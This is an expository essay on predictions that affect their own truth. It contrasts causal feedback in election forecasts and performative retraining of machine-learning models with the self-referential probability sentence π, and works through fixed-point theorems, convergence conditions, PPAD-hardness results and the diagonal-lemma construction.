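# Causal feedback and logical self-reference in predictions that affect their own truth

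## Two ways a prediction can depend on itself

A prediction can affect its own truth in two ways. It can change the event it is about, as when a published election forecast changes how people vote. Or it can be part of its own subject, as when a sentence states its own probability. Economists have worried about forecasts that change events since at least 1928, when Oskar Morgenstern argued that any economic forecast with enough authority and reach would alter the economy it described, and that this made economic forecasting impossible with theory and statistics alone (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023, *Performative Prediction*). Philosophers and logicians came to sentences about their own probability through the study of truth and rational belief. In both cases the right prediction depends on the prediction itself, but it is less clear how far the two problems are the same.

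Polls show voters who is ahead, and some voters act on it. *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, by Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues, describes a bandwagon effect, in which votes shift toward the leading party, and an underdog effect, in which they shift toward the trailing one. A poll can also keep people at home. A forecaster interviewed for *Good intentions, unintended consequences* (2024) recalled that in the British election Edward Heath won in 1970, Labour voters did not bother to turn out on a fine summer's day because they expected a landslide. This is only a recollection. Another participant doubted that forecasts change what voters do in France, but allowed that they might. Published research also differs on how strong the bandwagon and underdog effects are. But if a forecast moves even a few votes in a close race, a forecaster who ignores its effect will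 publish the wrong number.

The companion example needs no voters. Campbell-Moore (2015), in *How to Express Self-Referential Probability*, studies a sentence with the label π:

> (π) The probability of π is less than 1/2.

"Probability" here means the degree of belief of a particular agent, Annie. If Annie thinks π unlikely, then π is true, and she should have thought it likely. If she thinks it likely, or as likely as not, then π is false. Like the forecaster, she has to assign a probability to a claim whose truth depends on the probability she assigns.

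A formal language can produce a sentence like π without any labels. Logicians give each sentence a code number, so that statements about numbers can also serve as statements about sentences. If the language contains ordinary arithmetic and a predicate for probability, a theorem called the diagonal lemma yields a sentence equivalent to a statement about that same sentence's probability. One could ban such sentences, but Campbell-Moore objects that languages with the usual bans cannot easily express a plain claim like "Annie is certain that Billy is unsure about something", because it generalizes over everything Billy might believe.

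### Response functions and fixed points

A credence is the strength of an agent's belief in a proposition, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Probabilism* (2011) uses the word. It runs from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Credences and forecasts are calibrated when they match frequencies, so that the event happens on a fraction p of the occasions when the forecast is p. Mahtani (2014), in *Michael Caie's 'Calibration and Probabilism'*, illustrates this with a pack of 52 cards. Someone who, for each card, has a credence of 1/4 that it is a diamond is calibrated over the pack, because a quarter of the cards are diamonds.

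The response function r(p) is the probability that the event happens when the prediction is p. For a sentence, r(p) is its truth value when the credence is p, which is 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false. A fixed point is a value p with r(p) = p, and a prediction at a fixed point is self-consistent. If a forecaster repeatedly faces the same response function and publishes the same p each time, the event will happen in a fraction r(p) of the cases, so she is calibrated exactly when p is a fixed point.

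Suppose that a forecaster publishes the probability p that a certain party will win, and that voters lean toward the underdog so that

r(p) = 0.7 − 0.4p.

If she announces 0.7, the party wins with probability 0.42, and her forecast was too high. If she announces 0.3, it wins with probability 0.58, and she was too low. To find the forecast that survives its own publication she sets p = 0.7 − 0.4p, which gives 1.4p = 0.7, or p = 0.5. And r(0.5) is indeed 0.5. (The 0.7 in the formula is the party's chance after a published forecast of 0. Its chance if she publishes nothing at all is a separate number, which the formula does not contain.)

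The response can be graphed with p on the horizontal axis and r(p) on the vertical axis, both running from 0 to 1. Fixed points are where the response meets the diagonal r(p) = p. The voters' line falls from 0.7 at p = 0 to 0.3 at p = 1 and crosses the diagonal once, at p = 0.5. A bandwagon effect would give a rising line instead.

The graph for π has two flat pieces. The response is 1 for every credence below 1/2 and 0 for every credence from 1/2 up, since 1/2 is not less than 1/2. The response function therefore has a jump discontinuity at 1/2. The diagonal passes through the gap without touching either piece, so π has no fixed point.

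A jump alone does not settle the matter, as several cases from the philosophical literature show. Bowen (2021), in *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality*, adapts some of them from the philosopher Hilary Greaves. In Leap, James must jump a chasm in the Alps, and his chance of making it equals his confidence that he will. In Promotion, Alice's insecure boss prefers unconfident people, and her chance of promotion is 1 minus her credence that she will get it. Bowen then changes the boss's preference to a cutoff, so that Alice is promoted if and only if her credence is below 0.5. Campbell-Moore (2016), in *Self-Referential Probability*, adds a case with the opposite dependence, in which a yoga student can do a handstand if and only if her credence that she will manage it is at least 0.5.

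| Case | r(p) | Fixed points | What ties the outcome to p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underdog voters | 0.7 − 0.4p | 0.5 | voters read the forecast |
| Leap | p | every value from 0 to 1 | confidence improves the run-up |
| Promotion | 1 − p | 0.5 | the boss dislikes confidence |
| Handstand | 0 below 0.5, then 1 | 0 and 1 | self-doubt upsets balance |
| Promotion with a cutoff | 1 below 0.5, then 0 | none | the boss applies a threshold |
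| π | 1 below 0.5, then 0 | none | the truth condition of π |

The handstand's response function jumps as abruptly as π's, but upward, and the student is right whether she is sure of success or sure of failure. The last two rows have the same response function, although one is about an office and the other about a sentence, and its downward jump skips over the diagonal.

### Causal and semantic dependence

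In the election, publishing the forecast is an event that affects the vote, so the feedback is causal. A newspaper prints the forecast, people read it, and some of them change whether or how they vote. Each step is a fact about people that could have been otherwise. The paper might have had fewer readers, or the voters might have been more stubborn. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call the causal influence of predictions on their target performativity, and their examples from digital platforms work the same way. A recommendation system predicts that a visitor will like a video and displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. A traffic service predicts that a route is clear, drivers switch to it, and the route fills up.

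A forecaster can also prevent causal feedback by keeping her prediction to herself, so that it has no more effect on the outcome than an astronomer's prediction has on an eclipse. In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani distinguished between private predictions, which have no causal power, and public ones, which can alter the course of events.

Annie can't escape the dependence that way. Even if she hides her credence from everyone, π is still true if that credence is below 1/2 and false otherwise. The dependence is semantic, because the truth condition of π mentions her credence. The truth of π consists entirely in her credence being below 1/2, so no causal process links the two and no time passes between them.

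However, secrecy alone does not distinguish the two kinds of dependence. In Greaves's example, Alice also never announces her credence, but she is bad at acting, so her boss can tell from her manner how confident she is. Her credence still acts through a causal mechanism, which would stop working if she learned to hide her confidence.

Campbell-Moore distinguishes the two cases by the source of the equivalence. It follows from arithmetic that π is true exactly when Annie's credence in it is below 1/2, whereas the storyteller stipulates that Alice gets the job exactly when her credence is below 1/2. Alice might therefore not know how her boss thinks, in which case she can hold an ordinary credence about her prospects and notice nothing odd. The philosophers Andy Egan and Adam Elga went further in 2005. They argued that a rational person in Alice's position should never come to believe the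 equivalence about her job, however good her evidence looks, because she would then believe that her own considered opinion on the matter is reliably wrong. Campbell-Moore replies that Annie cannot avoid the problem this way, since the equivalence for π is a theorem. And if a theory of rational belief has to handle Annie's case anyway, it may as well let Alice learn the truth about her boss.

Campbell-Moore concludes that π can stand in for Alice's situation, provided that everyone involved is certain of the rule. The two cases match only if we hold the mechanism fixed and assume Alice fully knows it. But the boss may relent next week, or Alice may find another job. In real forecasting problems, usually nobody knows the mechanism.

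Semantic dependence also need not rest on a theorem. In another of Campbell-Moore's examples, a candidate named Smith says one day while campaigning that he does not have high credence in anything the future Prime Minister says that day. He does not know that he will win, so his remark applies to itself. An ordinary political fact makes the remark self-referential, but Smith's credence did not cause that fact, and there is no causal path from what he believes to whether the remark is true.

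### The sentence π and the liar

Bowen calls a close variant of π the Probabilistic Liar. *Logical Induction* (2016), a paper on algorithms that assign probabilities to mathematical statements, describes a version of the sentence tied to a specific day in similar terms. The name fits the back-and-forth reasoning that π sets off, but it is misleading about what goes wrong.

The ordinary liar is the sentence "this sentence is false". If it is true, then it is false, and if it is false, then it is true. Williams, in *Rational Illogicality*, gives a four-line argument for the version L, "L is not true". Either L or not L. If L, then both L and not L. If not L, then again both L and not L. So L and not L. The argument involves no agents or credences, only basic logic and the principle that a sentence is true exactly when things are as it states. The liar has no consistent truth value, and this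 is as much a problem for a bystander as for anyone else.

π does not produce a contradiction of this kind. It is true if Annie's credence is 0.3 and false if her credence is 0.8. Mahtani, discussing an argument by the philosopher Michael Caie, notes that a sentence of this form is not a liar sentence, because it can be true without contradiction. The problem is that Annie's credence does not match the truth value. The matching credence would have been 1 when hers was 0.3, and 0 when hers was 0.8.

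A mismatch between credence and truth value is normally unobjectionable, but Annie's differs from the ordinary kind in two ways. Someone with a credence of 1/4 that a face-down card is a diamond does not know its suit, whereas Annie can work out whether π is true as soon as she knows her own credence. The credence of 1/4 also matches the frequency of diamonds in the whole pack, but Annie's credence matches no such frequency. Mahtani considers a collection, of any size, of sentences built like Annie's and all given the same credence. If that credence is below a half, every sentence is true and the frequency of truths is 1. If it is a half or more, every sentence is false and the frequency is 0.

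Someone other than Annie who learns that her credence is 0.3 can be certain that π is true, because π is about Annie's credence and their certainty does not affect it. Mahtani compares this to what the philosopher Roy Sorensen calls a blindspot, a consistent claim that a particular person cannot truly believe, though someone else may be able to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* makes a related distinction between puzzles that depend on knowledge or belief and variants of the liar, which depend on truth. By that test, π belongs with the puzzles about belief, although it resembles the liar.

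We can write the liar as a rule that takes a truth value t to 1 − t. This rule has no fixed point if the only truth values are 0 and 1. If we also allow 1/2, as some theories of truth in effect do, it is a fixed point. Annie already has all the values between 0 and 1, but they do not help her, because the response to π is always 0 or 1.

### Questions about any such loop

So it matters which response functions can arise. A sentence whose truth depends only on an agent's credence in it is either true or false at each credence, so its response function takes only the values 0 and 1 and must jump unless it is constant. In an election, r(p) is a probability that reflects many people's reactions, so it can change gradually with p, although a single official whose decision switches at a cutoff is enough to make it jump.

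A continuous response function has a fixed point, by a theorem of Brouwer, but one that jumps may not, depending on how it jumps. Knowing that a fixed point exists is also not much use to a forecaster who cannot find it, and she will seldom know the whole function, only the outcomes that followed the forecasts she published. Where there is no fixed point, she cannot be calibrated with any single number, and Annie cannot both know her credence and have it match the truth. Each case requires giving up some condition, but not necessarily the same one.

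## Continuous responses: a consistent forecast exists but may be hard to reach

The argument against public forecasts that goes back to Morgenstern is usually presented as a regress. A forecaster publishes a number, people react to it, and their reaction makes it wrong. She can publish a new number that allows for the reaction, but people react to that one too, so she has to correct it again. If this never ends, it seems a public forecast can come true only by luck.

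Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, traces the question from Morgenstern to two replies from 1954, one by Grunberg and Modigliani and the other by Herbert Simon, who wrote about elections and had learned of the problem from a book by Friedrich Hayek. Both replies used newly popular fixed-point theorems to prove that a forecast can influence an outcome and still match it. Neither reply gave an efficient way to find such a forecast.

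For the underdog voters, with r(p) = 0.7 − 0.4p, the regress stops at the fixed point 0.5, because a forecast of 0.5 produces an outcome of 0.5. The 1954 papers showed that a fixed point does not require a linear response or these particular numbers.

### Proof for a single forecast

Suppose the response function r is continuous, so that a small enough change in the forecast changes the probability of the event as little as we like. Let h(p) = r(p) − p, the amount by which the forecast p is too low. Since r(0) and r(1) are probabilities, h(0) = r(0) ≥ 0 and h(1) = r(1) − 1 ≤ 0. Because h is also continuous, the intermediate value theorem implies that h(p) = 0 for some p in [0, 1]. This p is a fixed point, since r(p) = p.

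The proof requires only that voters' response to the forecast be continuous. Voters can follow the forecast or defy it, weakly or strongly. The proof does not cover the sentence π, because its response is discontinuous.

There may be more than one fixed point. Take a bandwagon effect in which voters pay little attention to a forecast near 0 or 1 but react strongly to one near the middle, for example

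r(p) = 3p² − 2p³.

This curve meets the diagonal at 0, 1/2 and 1, so a forecaster who only wants to be right could announce certain defeat, an even chance or certain victory.

### Brouwer's theorem

For an election with three parties, the forecast is a list of three vote shares that add up to 1, and the response is the list of shares the parties actually receive. (This fits the earlier definition of r if the event is that a randomly chosen voter votes for the party in question.) The possible forecasts form a triangle whose corners are the forecasts that give one party every vote. The intermediate value theorem no longer applies, because it relies on a continuous path along a line passing through every point between its ends, and a path in a triangle can go around a point.

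By Brouwer's theorem, which covers this case, every continuous function from a compact, convex set in d-dimensional space to itself has a fixed point. A set is compact if it is bounded and includes its boundary, and convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points.

Each premise is needed, as one-dimensional examples show. π is the counterexample when continuity is dropped. Without a bound, the function that adds 1 to every number on the real line has no fixed point. The set of permitted forecasts must also include its boundary. If a forecaster never announces certainty and the response to p is (1 + p)/2, the only consistent forecast is 1, which she has ruled out. Finally, the set must be convex. Suppose an editor bans forecasts between 0.4 and 0.6, and the response to p is 1 − p. Every permitted forecast below the gap then produces a response above it, and vice versa,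 while the only fixed point, 0.5, lies in the gap.

One proof of the theorem also explains why fixed points can be hard to find. The proof divides the triangle of forecasts into many small triangles and labels each of their vertices with the name of a party that has a positive share in the forecast and would receive no more than that share if the forecaster published that forecast. Such a party always exists, because the actual shares add up to 1 and so cannot all exceed the forecast ones. At a corner of the big triangle, only one party has a positive share, so only its name is possible. Along an edge, only two names are possible. Border's *Fixed point theory* calls a labelling that obeys these restrictions proper, and Sperner's lemma guarantees that some small triangle then has all three names at its vertices.

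For each party, that triangle contains a nearby forecast that the party does not beat. As the small triangles shrink, compactness ensures that some sequence of the three-name triangles converges to a point of the big triangle, and continuity ensures that no party beats its forecast at this point. Since both lists add up to 1, no party can fall short either, so the forecast is exactly right.

### Votes are whole numbers

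In 1982 the mathematician Karl Egil Aubert objected that Simon had no right to use the theorem, because votes come in whole numbers and the variables in an election are therefore not continuous. Aubert also doubted that mathematics alone could establish what is possible in society, and he thought the proof redundant, since experience had already shown that a public election forecast can come true. The philosophy journal *Inquiry* published a contribution by Aubert that year alongside *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* (1982), which called the real burden of Simon's proof "protosociological" rather than mathematical. Simon replied in the same issue and returned to the question in *On the possibility of accurate public prediction* (1997). The cosmologist John Barrow (1998) raised a similar objection to Aubert's point about whole numbers in *In short*, a letter to the *Times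 Higher Education Supplement*, writing that Brouwer's theorem "simply cannot be applied to discrete systems like choices".

Aubert and Barrow are right that the theorem does not literally apply, but we can calculate how much this matters. Let r(p) be a smooth curve for a party's vote share, and suppose the actual share is r(p) rounded to the nearest whole number of votes out of N. The smooth curve has a fixed point p\*, where r(p\*) = p\*. If the forecaster publishes p\*, her forecast is wrong by at most half a vote, which is 1/(2N) of the electorate.

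With three voters, rounding to whole votes causes a serious error. If the vote share follows the underdog line 0.7 − 0.4p, a forecast of 1/3 gives 0.567, which rounds to two of the three votes, or 2/3. A forecast of 2/3 gives 0.433, which rounds to one vote, or 1/3. A forecast of 0 brings two votes and a forecast of 1 brings one, so no forecast is exactly right. The best forecast is 1/2, which misses by 1/6. This line has no exact fixed point for any odd number of voters. But with 1,001 voters the forecast of 1/2 misses by only 1/2002, or about 0.05 percentage points, and in a national election the error is far too small for a pollster to measure.

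The calculation assumes that rounding is the only departure from the smooth curve. This is reasonable if voters change their minds at different forecasts, so that each small change in p moves only a few of them. But if a million people all switch at exactly 50 percent, the vote count jumps by a million there, and no forecast may be nearly correct.

The objection also has more force against a forecast of who wins, because one vote can decide the winner. If a forecaster knew exactly how each voter would react, a candidate's probability of winning would be either 0 or 1 for any forecast she published. Her uncertainty about the voters and about polling day makes that probability change smoothly with the forecast.

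The complaint about "protosociology" seems to me the better one. The theorem proves that a self-consistent number exists if the public's reaction is a fixed, continuous function of the published number. That condition is an empirical assumption about people, and it could easily fail, for example if voters respond differently once they learn that the forecaster has adjusted her figures to allow for their reaction. However, Morgenstern claimed that authoritative public forecasts must defeat themselves, and a conditional proof is enough to refute that claim.

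### From forecasts to trained models

In 2020 Hardt, Mendler-Dünner, Juan Perdomo and Tijana Zrnic posed the same problem for machine learning. A predictive model is a formula with adjustable numbers called parameters, written together as θ. A loss function scores how bad a prediction is, and training selects the parameters with the lowest average loss on a set of data. The data ordinarily come from a fixed source, but here they depend on the model in use. The distribution map D(θ) gives the distribution of data that results from deploying the model with parameters θ.

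Retraining fits a new model to the data that the last one brought about. It takes θ to

G(θ) = the θ′ with the lowest average loss on D(θ).

A model is performatively stable if G(θ) = θ. Someone who deploys it, collects the resulting data and retrains will get the same model back.

A single forecast is a special case. Let the model be one number p, and let the loss be the squared error (y − p)², where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The number with the lowest average squared error is the frequency of the event. When the forecast is p, that frequency is r(p), so retraining replaces p with r(p). The model is therefore stable exactly when r(p) = p, which is also the condition for a self-consistent forecast.

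Hardt and Mendler-Dünner and their co-authors use a biased coin to show how this works when the prediction also depends on a feature. Suppose that there are two groups, coded x = 1 and x = −1, and that the model predicts 1/2 + θx. With no effect from the predictions, the event would have probability 0.7 in one group and 0.3 in the other, but the predictions push the groups apart, so that the true probability is 1/2 + 0.2x + 0.25θx. Retraining then takes θ to 0.2 + 0.25θ. Starting from 0, successive models have θ equal to 0.2, 0.25, 0.2625 and so on, and they approach the stable value 0.2/0.75, or about 0.267. At that point the model predicts 0.767 for the first group, and 0.767 is the frequency its predictions bring about. (The stable model need not be the one with the lowest loss when each model is judged on its own data.)

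A general proof that a stable model exists needs more than Brouwer's theorem, because several models may tie for the lowest loss, making G(θ) a set of models. Shizuo Kakutani extended the theorem to this case in 1941. If each point of a compact, convex set is assigned a nonempty, closed and convex subset, and these subsets vary without sudden gaps (upper hemicontinuity), then some point belongs to its own subset.

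Hardt, Mendler-Dünner and their co-authors apply Kakutani's theorem under three assumptions. The set of allowed parameters is compact and convex, the loss is continuous and is convex in the parameters, and a small change in the model causes at most a proportionally small change in the data. Continuity and compactness ensure that each distribution has a best model and that the set of best models varies with the distribution in the way the theorem requires. Because the loss is convex, if two models tie for best, every model on the line between them is also best, so the set of best models is convex. The theorem then implies that some model is among the best for the data it produces.

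An example from the same paper shows how ties can create a stable point. The model is a number θ between −1 and 1, the data consist of a single value y equal to a small multiple of θ, and the loss is proportional to yθ. If the deployed θ is positive, then y is positive and the best reply is −1. If θ is negative, the best reply is 1. The best reply therefore jumps downward at 0, as in the case where π has no fixed point. But at θ = 0 itself, y is 0, so every model has the same loss and G(0) is the whole interval from −1 to 1. These ties fill the gap in the graph and make 0 stable. Retraining from any other start never reaches 0, because it goes to 1 or −1 and then alternates between the two forever.

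This existence proof needs a loss that is convex in the parameters, as in linear and logistic regression, so it fails for neural networks. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) uses a weaker condition that suits non-convex losses: no small change to the model would reduce its loss on the data that its own predictions produce. Models that meet this condition exist in many more settings.

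### When repeated correction works

In 1963, the philosopher Roger Buck took Grunberg and Modigliani to mean that a correct public forecast is possible as long as the corrected forecasts converge, so that the forecaster eventually catches up with the public's reactions. They replied in 1965 that he had misunderstood their theorem, which shows that a correct forecast exists whether or not the corrections converge on it.

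For the underdog voters, the forecasts do converge to 0.5. If the forecaster publishes 0.7 and then keeps publishing whatever result the last forecast produced, her next forecasts are 0.42, 0.532, 0.487 and 0.505. Each is on the opposite side of 0.5 from the one before and 0.4 times as far from it.

Now let the voters react more strongly, with

r(p) = 1.25 − 1.5p,

cut off at 0 and 1 where the formula leaves that range. The function is still continuous and still has its fixed point at 0.5. But if the forecaster starts from 0.52, the next forecasts are 0.47, 0.545, 0.433, 0.601, 0.348, 0.728 and 0.158, and after that she alternates between 1 and 0. Starting almost exactly right doesn't help her.

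The slope of r at the fixed point makes the difference. Close to p\* the response is approximately a straight line, so that

r(p) − p\* ≈ r′(p\*) × (p − p\*).

Each correction multiplies the error by the slope r′(p\*). If the slope is between −1 and 1, forecasts that start close enough to p\* converge to it. If it is above 1 or below −1, they move away. At exactly −1 they can cycle, as with Alice's promotion, where r(p) = 1 − p and a forecast of 0.3 leads to 0.7 and then back to 0.3. The bandwagon curve 3p² − 2p³ has slope 0 at p = 0 and p = 1, and slope 1.5 at p = 0.5. Forecasts that start at 0.45 fall to 0.425, then 0.389, and eventually to 0, while those that start at 0.55 rise to 1. The even-odds forecast is as self-consistent as the other two, but a forecaster who learns by correction will never arrive at it, and her starting point determines whether she eventually predicts defeat or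 victory.

A forecaster can easily avoid overshooting by correcting only part of the way. If the forecaster facing the steep line publishes the average of her last forecast and its outcome, her forecasts go from 0.52 to 0.495 to 0.501. Smaller steps do not help in the middle of the bandwagon curve, because the correction there moves the forecast in the wrong direction.

For models with many parameters, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner and their co-authors give a corresponding condition. It combines three quantities:

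- The sensitivity ε limits how much the data move when the model changes. If two models differ by a distance d, the data distributions they produce differ by at most εd. The distance between distributions is the earth mover's distance, which is the least average distance by which one has to shift the data points to turn one distribution into the other.
- The smoothness β limits how quickly the gradient of the loss (its slope in each parameter) changes, per unit of change in either the model or the data.
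- The strong convexity γ is a lower limit on how sharply the loss curves upward around its minimum. A flat-bottomed loss has γ = 0.

If εβ/γ < 1, there is exactly one stable model, and retraining converges to it from any start. Suppose two deployed models differ by d. Their data differ by at most εd, which changes the gradient of the loss by at most βεd. Since the loss curves upward at a rate of at least γ, the retrained models differ by at most (εβ/γ)d. Retraining is therefore a contraction, meaning that it shrinks all distances by at least a fixed factor, and by Banach's fixed-point theorem, repeating a contraction leads to a unique fixed point. For the single forecast with squared error, β and γ are equal and ε is the steepest slope of r, so the condition is that this slope is below 1.

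Convergence can be much slower when the ratio is close to 1. With a ratio of 0.5, ten rounds of retraining bring the model a thousand times closer to the stable one. With a ratio of 0.99, the guarantee requires 688 rounds for the same improvement, or 57 years of monthly retraining. The guarantee also assumes that each round uses the full distribution. For retraining on samples, the paper's result requires a ratio below 1/2, and the number of samples required grows exponentially with the number of features in the data.

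None of the assumptions can be dropped. The alternation between 1 and −1 above came from a loss with γ = 0, and it occurs however small the sensitivity is. The paper's example of too high a sensitivity uses a squared loss, with θ free to be any real number and all the data at 1 + εθ. With ε = 1 there is no stable model, because retraining always adds 1 to θ, like the function that adds 1 on the endless line. With ε = 2 there is a stable model at θ = −1, but retraining from 0 gives 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on without end.

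These are worst cases, so retraining may still converge when the ratio is above 1. The paper also reports a simulation of credit scoring based on records of 18,357 people, in which applicants adjust three of their ten features, such as the number of open credit lines, to look safer. Retraining settled within a few rounds when applicants adjusted little, but failed to settle when they adjusted a lot. The authors also tried a variant that takes one small step toward the new best model at each deployment. It too converged at low sensitivities, even though none of the settings they tried met the theoretical condition for that variant, so the bound can be considerably stricter than necessary. The records came from real borrowers, but the authors wrote the rule for how applicants respond, so the simulation doesn't show how sensitive actual applicants are.

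### Just past the bound

A cleverer procedure might find the stable model when plain retraining does not. Verifying that a model is stable is simple because it takes only the model and the data it produces, as Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*. They add that someone who knows the distribution map well enough to simulate it can do all the retraining on a computer and deploy only the final result.

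Anagnostides and colleagues showed in January 2026 that finding even an approximately stable model is still PPAD-hard in general once the ratio εβ/γ is slightly above 1.

PPAD is a class of search problems in which a solution is certain to exist, and Sperner's lemma illustrates why. A side of a small triangle is a door if one end has the name of party A and the other has the name of party B. A walk enters the big triangle through a door on its edge. The small triangle behind the door either has C at its third vertex, in which case the search is over, or has exactly one other door, which leads to the next triangle. The walk never returns to a triangle it has visited. It may come out through another door on the edge, but the number of doors there is odd, so at least one walk ends inside, at a triangle with all three names. That walk may pass through an enormous number of triangles before it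 ends.

More generally, a PPAD problem gives a network of one-way paths and a node where one path begins. Each node has at most one way in and one way out. The task is to find the end of any path, or another beginning. The network is given only by a rule for computing a node's neighbours, so a short rule can describe exponentially many nodes. A problem is PPAD-hard if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every PPAD problem. PPAD includes the problem of finding a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Nobody knows a fast method for finding one, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

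The proof uses the same partial correction that helped the forecaster with the steep line. It starts with a function T whose fixed points are hard to find, and builds a prediction problem in which retraining moves the model only a small fraction λ of the way from θ to T(θ). The fixed points are still those of T, but each step changes the model so little that the ratio εβ/γ is barely above 1. If T stretches distances by a factor of at most L, the ratio is at most 1 + λL. However, an error of a given size in T appears only λ times as large in the new problem, so the search has to be correspondingly more exact. This is why the excess over 1 in the result depends on the tolerance. Hard cases exist with a ratio of about 1.007 or less if the tolerance is 0.0001, and with a ratio still closer to 1 if the tolerance is finer.

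Finding a stable model can be computationally hard even when the response is simple. Anagnostides and colleagues show this for a squared loss, parameters between 0 and 1, and data that depend on the parameters through a linear formula plus a constant. Without the limits, one could find the stable model by solving a set of linear equations. The limits make the problem hard because one must also work out which parameters equal 0 or 1, and the number of combinations doubles with each added parameter.

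They also prove a limit that does not depend on any unproven assumption about PPAD. If the only way for a procedure to get information about the response is to test a proposed model and observe the model that retraining produces, the number of trials needed in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

When the ratio is exactly 1, plain retraining may circle forever, but Halpern iteration, which mixes each retrained model with the initial one, finds an approximately stable model. The number of steps it needs is inversely proportional to the tolerance. Other methods work for ratios very slightly above 1. Adding a penalty to the loss that holds the parameters near a chosen value increases γ, which can force the ratio below 1. But the resulting model is stable for the penalized loss rather than the original one, and Anagnostides and colleagues warn that a strong penalty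 can eliminate the stable models that were worth finding.

PPAD-hardness is a worst-case result proved with constructed instances, so it does not show that the problem is hard for the feedback loops around real lending or recommendation models. For strategic classification in its standard form, where people adjust their features at a cost to get a better decision, the complexity of finding a stable model is still open, and the authors suspect it may be easier. The theorem also applies only to a single fixed model, not to a mixture of models from which the deployer draws at random.

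The hardness result does not apply to a single forecast between 0 and 1. The proofs need either a growing number of parameters or, with just two, a tolerance that shrinks exponentially. With one number, the forecaster can use the intermediate value theorem to narrow down the location of a fixed point. She publishes 0.5. If the event then happens more than half the time, there is a fixed point above 0.5, and otherwise there is one at or below it. She publishes the midpoint of the half that remains, and so on. After ten forecasts she has confined a fixed point to an interval of width 1/1024. This works for any continuous response, including the steep line, where repeated correction eventually makes the forecast swing wildly.

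The forecaster lacks the data to use this method. She must determine whether r(p) is above or below p, but she sees only whether the event happened. To estimate a probability near 1/2 to within one percentage point, she needs roughly ten thousand occasions with the same forecast and the same response, and a country that votes every four or five years holds far too few elections. She needs much less data if she forecasts the vote share, because each election gives a direct reading of r(p), although the electorate will have changed by the next one. She would also have to publish several forecasts that she expects to be wrong, and may lose the readers whose reaction she is trying to measure.

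Making many forecasts is no harder than making one if each affects only its own outcome, because a forecaster can search for each fixed point separately. The difficulty that Anagnostides and colleagues describe arises when the outcomes interact. For example, when a traffic service corrects its prediction for one road, traffic changes on other roads and makes the predictions for them wrong.

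## A sentence that defeats every credence

A forecaster whose readers respond continuously can be sure that a self-consistent forecast exists, even if she never finds it. Annie has no self-consistent credence in π, because the response function for π jumps across the diagonal and so has no fixed point.

### Building π out of arithmetic

By the diagonal lemma, for any condition that a language can express about its own sentences, there is a sentence that, provably, holds exactly when it meets that condition. The proof uses coding and substitution.

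Coding assigns each string of symbols a different number, which can be computed from the string. The sentence "Annie's credence in the sentence with code n is at least 1/2" is then a statement about the number n.

Substitution works on formulas with a blank, written v, such as "v is even". Let sub(m, n) be the code of what we get by putting the number n in the blank of the formula with code m. Since sub is a computation on whole numbers, arithmetic can define it and prove each of its results, just as it can prove that 7 + 5 = 12.

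The trick is to put a formula's own code into its blank. Take the formula

A(v): Annie's credence in the sentence with code sub(v, v) is not 1/2 or more.

Like any other formula, A(v) has a code. Real codes are enormous, but suppose that this one is 5081. Putting 5081 in the blank gives

π: Annie's credence in the sentence with code sub(5081, 5081) is not 1/2 or more.

To find out which sentence π is about, we compute sub(5081, 5081). We take the formula with code 5081, which is A(v), and put 5081 in its blank. The result is π. So arithmetic proves that sub(5081, 5081) is the code of π, and therefore proves the equivalence

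π ↔ Annie's credence in π is not 1/2 or more.

If a credence is a single number, "not 1/2 or more" means "below 1/2", so this is the sentence we started with. It refers to itself through an arithmetical description of its own code number, without using a label or a word like "this". Peano arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, is strong enough for every step. If we replace the condition on Annie's credence with "is not true", the same steps produce the liar sentence.

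Some logics block the construction by treating "Annie has a credence of at least 1/2 that" as an operator like "not", which attaches to a sentence instead of to its code number, so there is no blank for a number to fill. However, Campbell-Moore points out that adding the rule about Alice's promotion to such a logic directly introduces a sentence of the same kind as π, and the same problems return.

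### A contradiction from three premises

The lack of a fixed point is not yet a contradiction, since Annie could simply be wrong about π. We get a contradiction only if she also knows enough about herself to notice, which takes three premises:

- Probability: Annie's credences obey the probability axioms. They are never negative, logical truths get 1, and her credence that one or the other of two incompatible claims holds is the sum of her credences in each.
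- Introspection: she is certain what her own credences are. If her credence in π is below 1/2, she is certain that it is, and if it is 1/2 or more, she is certain of that.
- Equivalence: she is certain that π holds exactly when her credence in π is below 1/2.

Write c(X) for her credence in X, and let B be the claim that her credence in π is below 1/2.

| Line | Claim | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | c(π ↔ B) = 1 | equivalence |
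| 2 | c(π) = c(B) | line 1, probability |
| 3 | Suppose c(π) < 1/2. Then c(B) = 1 | introspection |
| 4 | So c(π) = 1, contrary to the supposition | lines 2 and 3 |
| 5 | Suppose instead c(π) ≥ 1/2. Then c(not B) = 1 | introspection |
| 6 | So c(B) = 0 | line 5, probability |
| 7 | So c(π) = 0, contrary to the supposition | lines 2 and 6 |

Line 2 holds because she is certain of the equivalence, and so gives zero credence to one of π and B holding without the other. Her credence in each therefore equals her credence that both hold. The two suppositions cover every number from 0 to 1, so no number can be her credence in π.

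Annie still faces the contradiction if she is slightly uncertain. Suppose she has a doubt of ε about the equivalence and a doubt of δ about which side of 1/2 her credence is on. Then c(π) and c(B) can differ by at most ε, and c(B) is within δ of 1 or of 0. Line 4 becomes c(π) ≥ 1 − δ − ε and line 7 becomes c(π) ≤ δ + ε. Both still contradict their suppositions as long as δ + ε is less than 1/2. Since the equivalence for π is a theorem, a competent reasoner has no doubt about it, so Annie escapes only if she is at most 50 percent confident of the side her credence is actually on. As Schechter notes in *A Liar-Like Paradox for Rational Reflection Principles*, the philosopher Michael Caie's version of the argument assumes only that a rational person could be more than 50 percent confident of the correct side.

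### Sentences made to order

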